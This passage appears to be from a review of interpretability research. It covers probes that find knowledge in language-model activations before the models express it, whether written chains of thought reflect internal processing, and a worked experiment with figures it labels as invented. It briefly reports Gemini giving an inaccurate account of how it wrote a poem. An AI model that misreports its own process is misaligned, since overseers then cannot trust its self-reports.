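In early checkpoints, knowledge often appears in the activations before the model can use it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found this in Pythia-6.9B for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model can use only its current output stage, and it starts to express the information once its activations and output stage line up. A mismatch this early in training may therefore involve only one idea, which the model cannot yet express.

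Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small models on eight tasks, from copying to multiplication, and saved at least 200 checkpoints in most runs. Probes could find correct answers before the models gave them. On hard tasks, a measure of variation in the activations also changed well before performance improved. On easy tasks, the models learned too fast for a delay to be visible. If delays are easier to see on harder tasks, researchers have to allow for task difficulty before they treat a mismatch as a stage of learning.

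Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, counted mismatches directly. They gave Pythia-1.4B six names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting words and a question about one name's task. When the model answered wrongly, they checked whether a probe identified the right task. Random guessing among the six tasks would be right 17% of the time.

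| Training step | Wrong answers out of 400 | Probe right on these |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 (23%) |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 (23%) |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 (51%) |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 (83%) |

Children's mismatches tend to appear during learning and then fade. Pythia still got two thirds of the questions wrong at the last checkpoint, so it may never have reached the stage where mismatches fade. The researchers also had no record of which questions each checkpoint got wrong, so they could not follow individual questions from a mismatch to a correct answer.

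These mismatches also don't show that the right answer was missing from the model's output. The scores behind a wrong answer may still reveal the right one, as with Qwen3-0.6B, which answered yes to every logic problem. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore compared a classifier given only the scores for the possible answers with one given the final activations. On the last checkpoint's errors, the classifier given scores was right 18.1% of the time and the one given activations 14.0%. Both were so inaccurate that the comparison was unlikely to reveal hidden information.

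The scores can also serve as a recognition test, because they show what probability the model assigns to an answer it did not give. In 147 of the 225 late mismatches, the probe found the right task, but the model gave that task a probability of less than one in six.

Another check is to run the probe on an untrained network. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), probes for one property of geometric problems scored 0.72 to 0.74 on trained models, where 1 is perfect, and 0.68 to 0.69 on networks with random weights. Most of the probes' success therefore did not depend on what the models had learned.

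Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can reveal changes that can't be seen in the final model alone. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained GPT-2 to reason with vectors instead of written steps. The model had to decide which of two places it could reach through a network of connections described in words. Between the 11th and 20th passes through the training data, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But when the researchers edited a connection so that the other answer became correct, the share of originally correct answers that switched to the new one fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. A GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps switched in 72.5% of such cases, and one trained to answer directly switched in 0.3%. On this task, writing out the steps seems to have kept the model's answer dependent on the facts in the question.

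Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared probes and written reasoning in three versions of Olmo 3 7B doing addition. The first had trained on example answers, the second also on preferences between answers, and the third also with reinforcement learning. Probes recovered the carried digits about equally well in the first and third versions. But when Dalton gave each version's reasoning to the others, all three were most accurate with the third version's text. Given the same text, the three versions were about equally accurate.

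This suggests the later training improved what the model wrote more than how well it used the text. But the versions may simply have copied an answer from the reasoning. The third version also sometimes failed to finish, and Dalton analysed only completed texts. That version's accuracy was 6.2 percentage points higher with reasoning than without, not reliably more than the first version's gain.

### Text learned from people

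A model's written reasoning can resemble a person's without recording a similar process. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. It claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not do. They argue that a report is introspective only if the internal state it describes helped cause the report. Gemini's report most likely came from the many accounts of writing in its training text.

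Models may also have learned from the wrong kind of human text. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks from ten students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems, and asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next remark. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model set out a whole solution. It also overestimated how often the students would succeed. On average, it gave them a 69% chance of getting the next step right, but they did so about 36% of the time. With more information about the problem, its estimate rose to 83%.

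Borchers and colleagues found that asking a model to "think aloud" can produce something much closer to a textbook explanation than to a person's speech. They suggest this is because models learn from experts' polished solutions and lack the memory limits that make people's speech fragmentary. The experiment tested how well a model imitates a student, so it does not show how a model's reasoning on its own problems relates to its activations.

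Models also differ from people in that reinforcement learning usually rewards only their answers. This difference is partly one of degree, since people also learn from others how to explain themselves, and teachers often reward them for answers. But a model can write words that express hesitation, planning or self-correction because such words were common in its training text or helped it earn rewards. These words should therefore count as evidence about its thinking only when changing them changes the answer, or when its activations provide independent support.

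### A worked mismatch experiment

Researchers could test whether models learn fastest on problems where their activations already contain the right answer. As an example with invented figures, suppose they collect 1,000 four-option multiple-choice problems that a model always gets wrong after writing a chain of thought. They train a probe on other problems, then apply it to the model's activations at the end of each question, before the model writes anything. The probe finds the right answer to 400 problems and misses it on the other 600.

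For each problem, the researchers prepare a partner problem that requires the same knowledge but has different wording and a different answer. They keep only partners that the model also gets wrong. This meets Brainerd's two requirements for studies of readiness to learn. They then train the model on all 1,000 original problems, with equal practice on each, and test it on the partners. Training a fresh copy of the model on each small batch would limit how much the model learns about one problem from practice on another.

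The model now solves 240 of the 400 partner problems where the probe had been right (60%), and 260 of the other 600 (43%). The model may already have had partial knowledge of those 400 problems, or they may have been easier to learn. To find out which, the researchers need a measure of difficulty from before the training. They could combine the probability the model gave to the right answer with the share of similar models that solved the problem. The table shows two possible results with the same totals.

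| Problems | Number | Solved, if the set was easier | Solved, if there was partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, probe right | 300 | 210 (70%) | 186 (62%) |
| Easier, probe wrong | 200 | 140 (70%) | 100 (50%) |
| Harder, probe right | 100 | 30 (30%) | 54 (54%) |
| Harder, probe wrong | 400 | 120 (30%) | 160 (40%) |

In the first result, the probe's success makes no difference among problems of equal difficulty. The overall gap appears only because 75% of the problems in the first group were easier, compared with 33% in the second. In the second result, a gap of 12 points remains among the easier problems and 14 among the harder ones. The average gap is 13 points (95% interval about 6 to 20, if the problems are independent).

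Two levels of difficulty are crude, so the researchers should also sort the problems using a probe on a different model. If that probe predicts the first model's learning as well as the first model's own probe does, it is probably detecting easier problems rather than knowledge specific to the first model. They should also try a classifier that sees only the first model's output scores. If the classifier predicts learning as well as the first model's probe, the model had partial knowledge, but that knowledge already showed in its output.

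Lucky guesses would make the gap look smaller. Suppose the right answer is readable in x problems and the probe guesses among four options on the rest:

x + (1,000 − x)/4 = 400, so x = 200

Only half of the probe's 400 successes would then reflect readable answers. The real difference in learning could be about twice the 13 points.

To test whether the information itself causes the faster learning, the researchers could train two copies of the model, removing the probe's direction from one copy's activations throughout training. If that copy lost its advantage on the 400 problems but learned the other 600 as well as the unaltered copy, the information probably helped the model learn.
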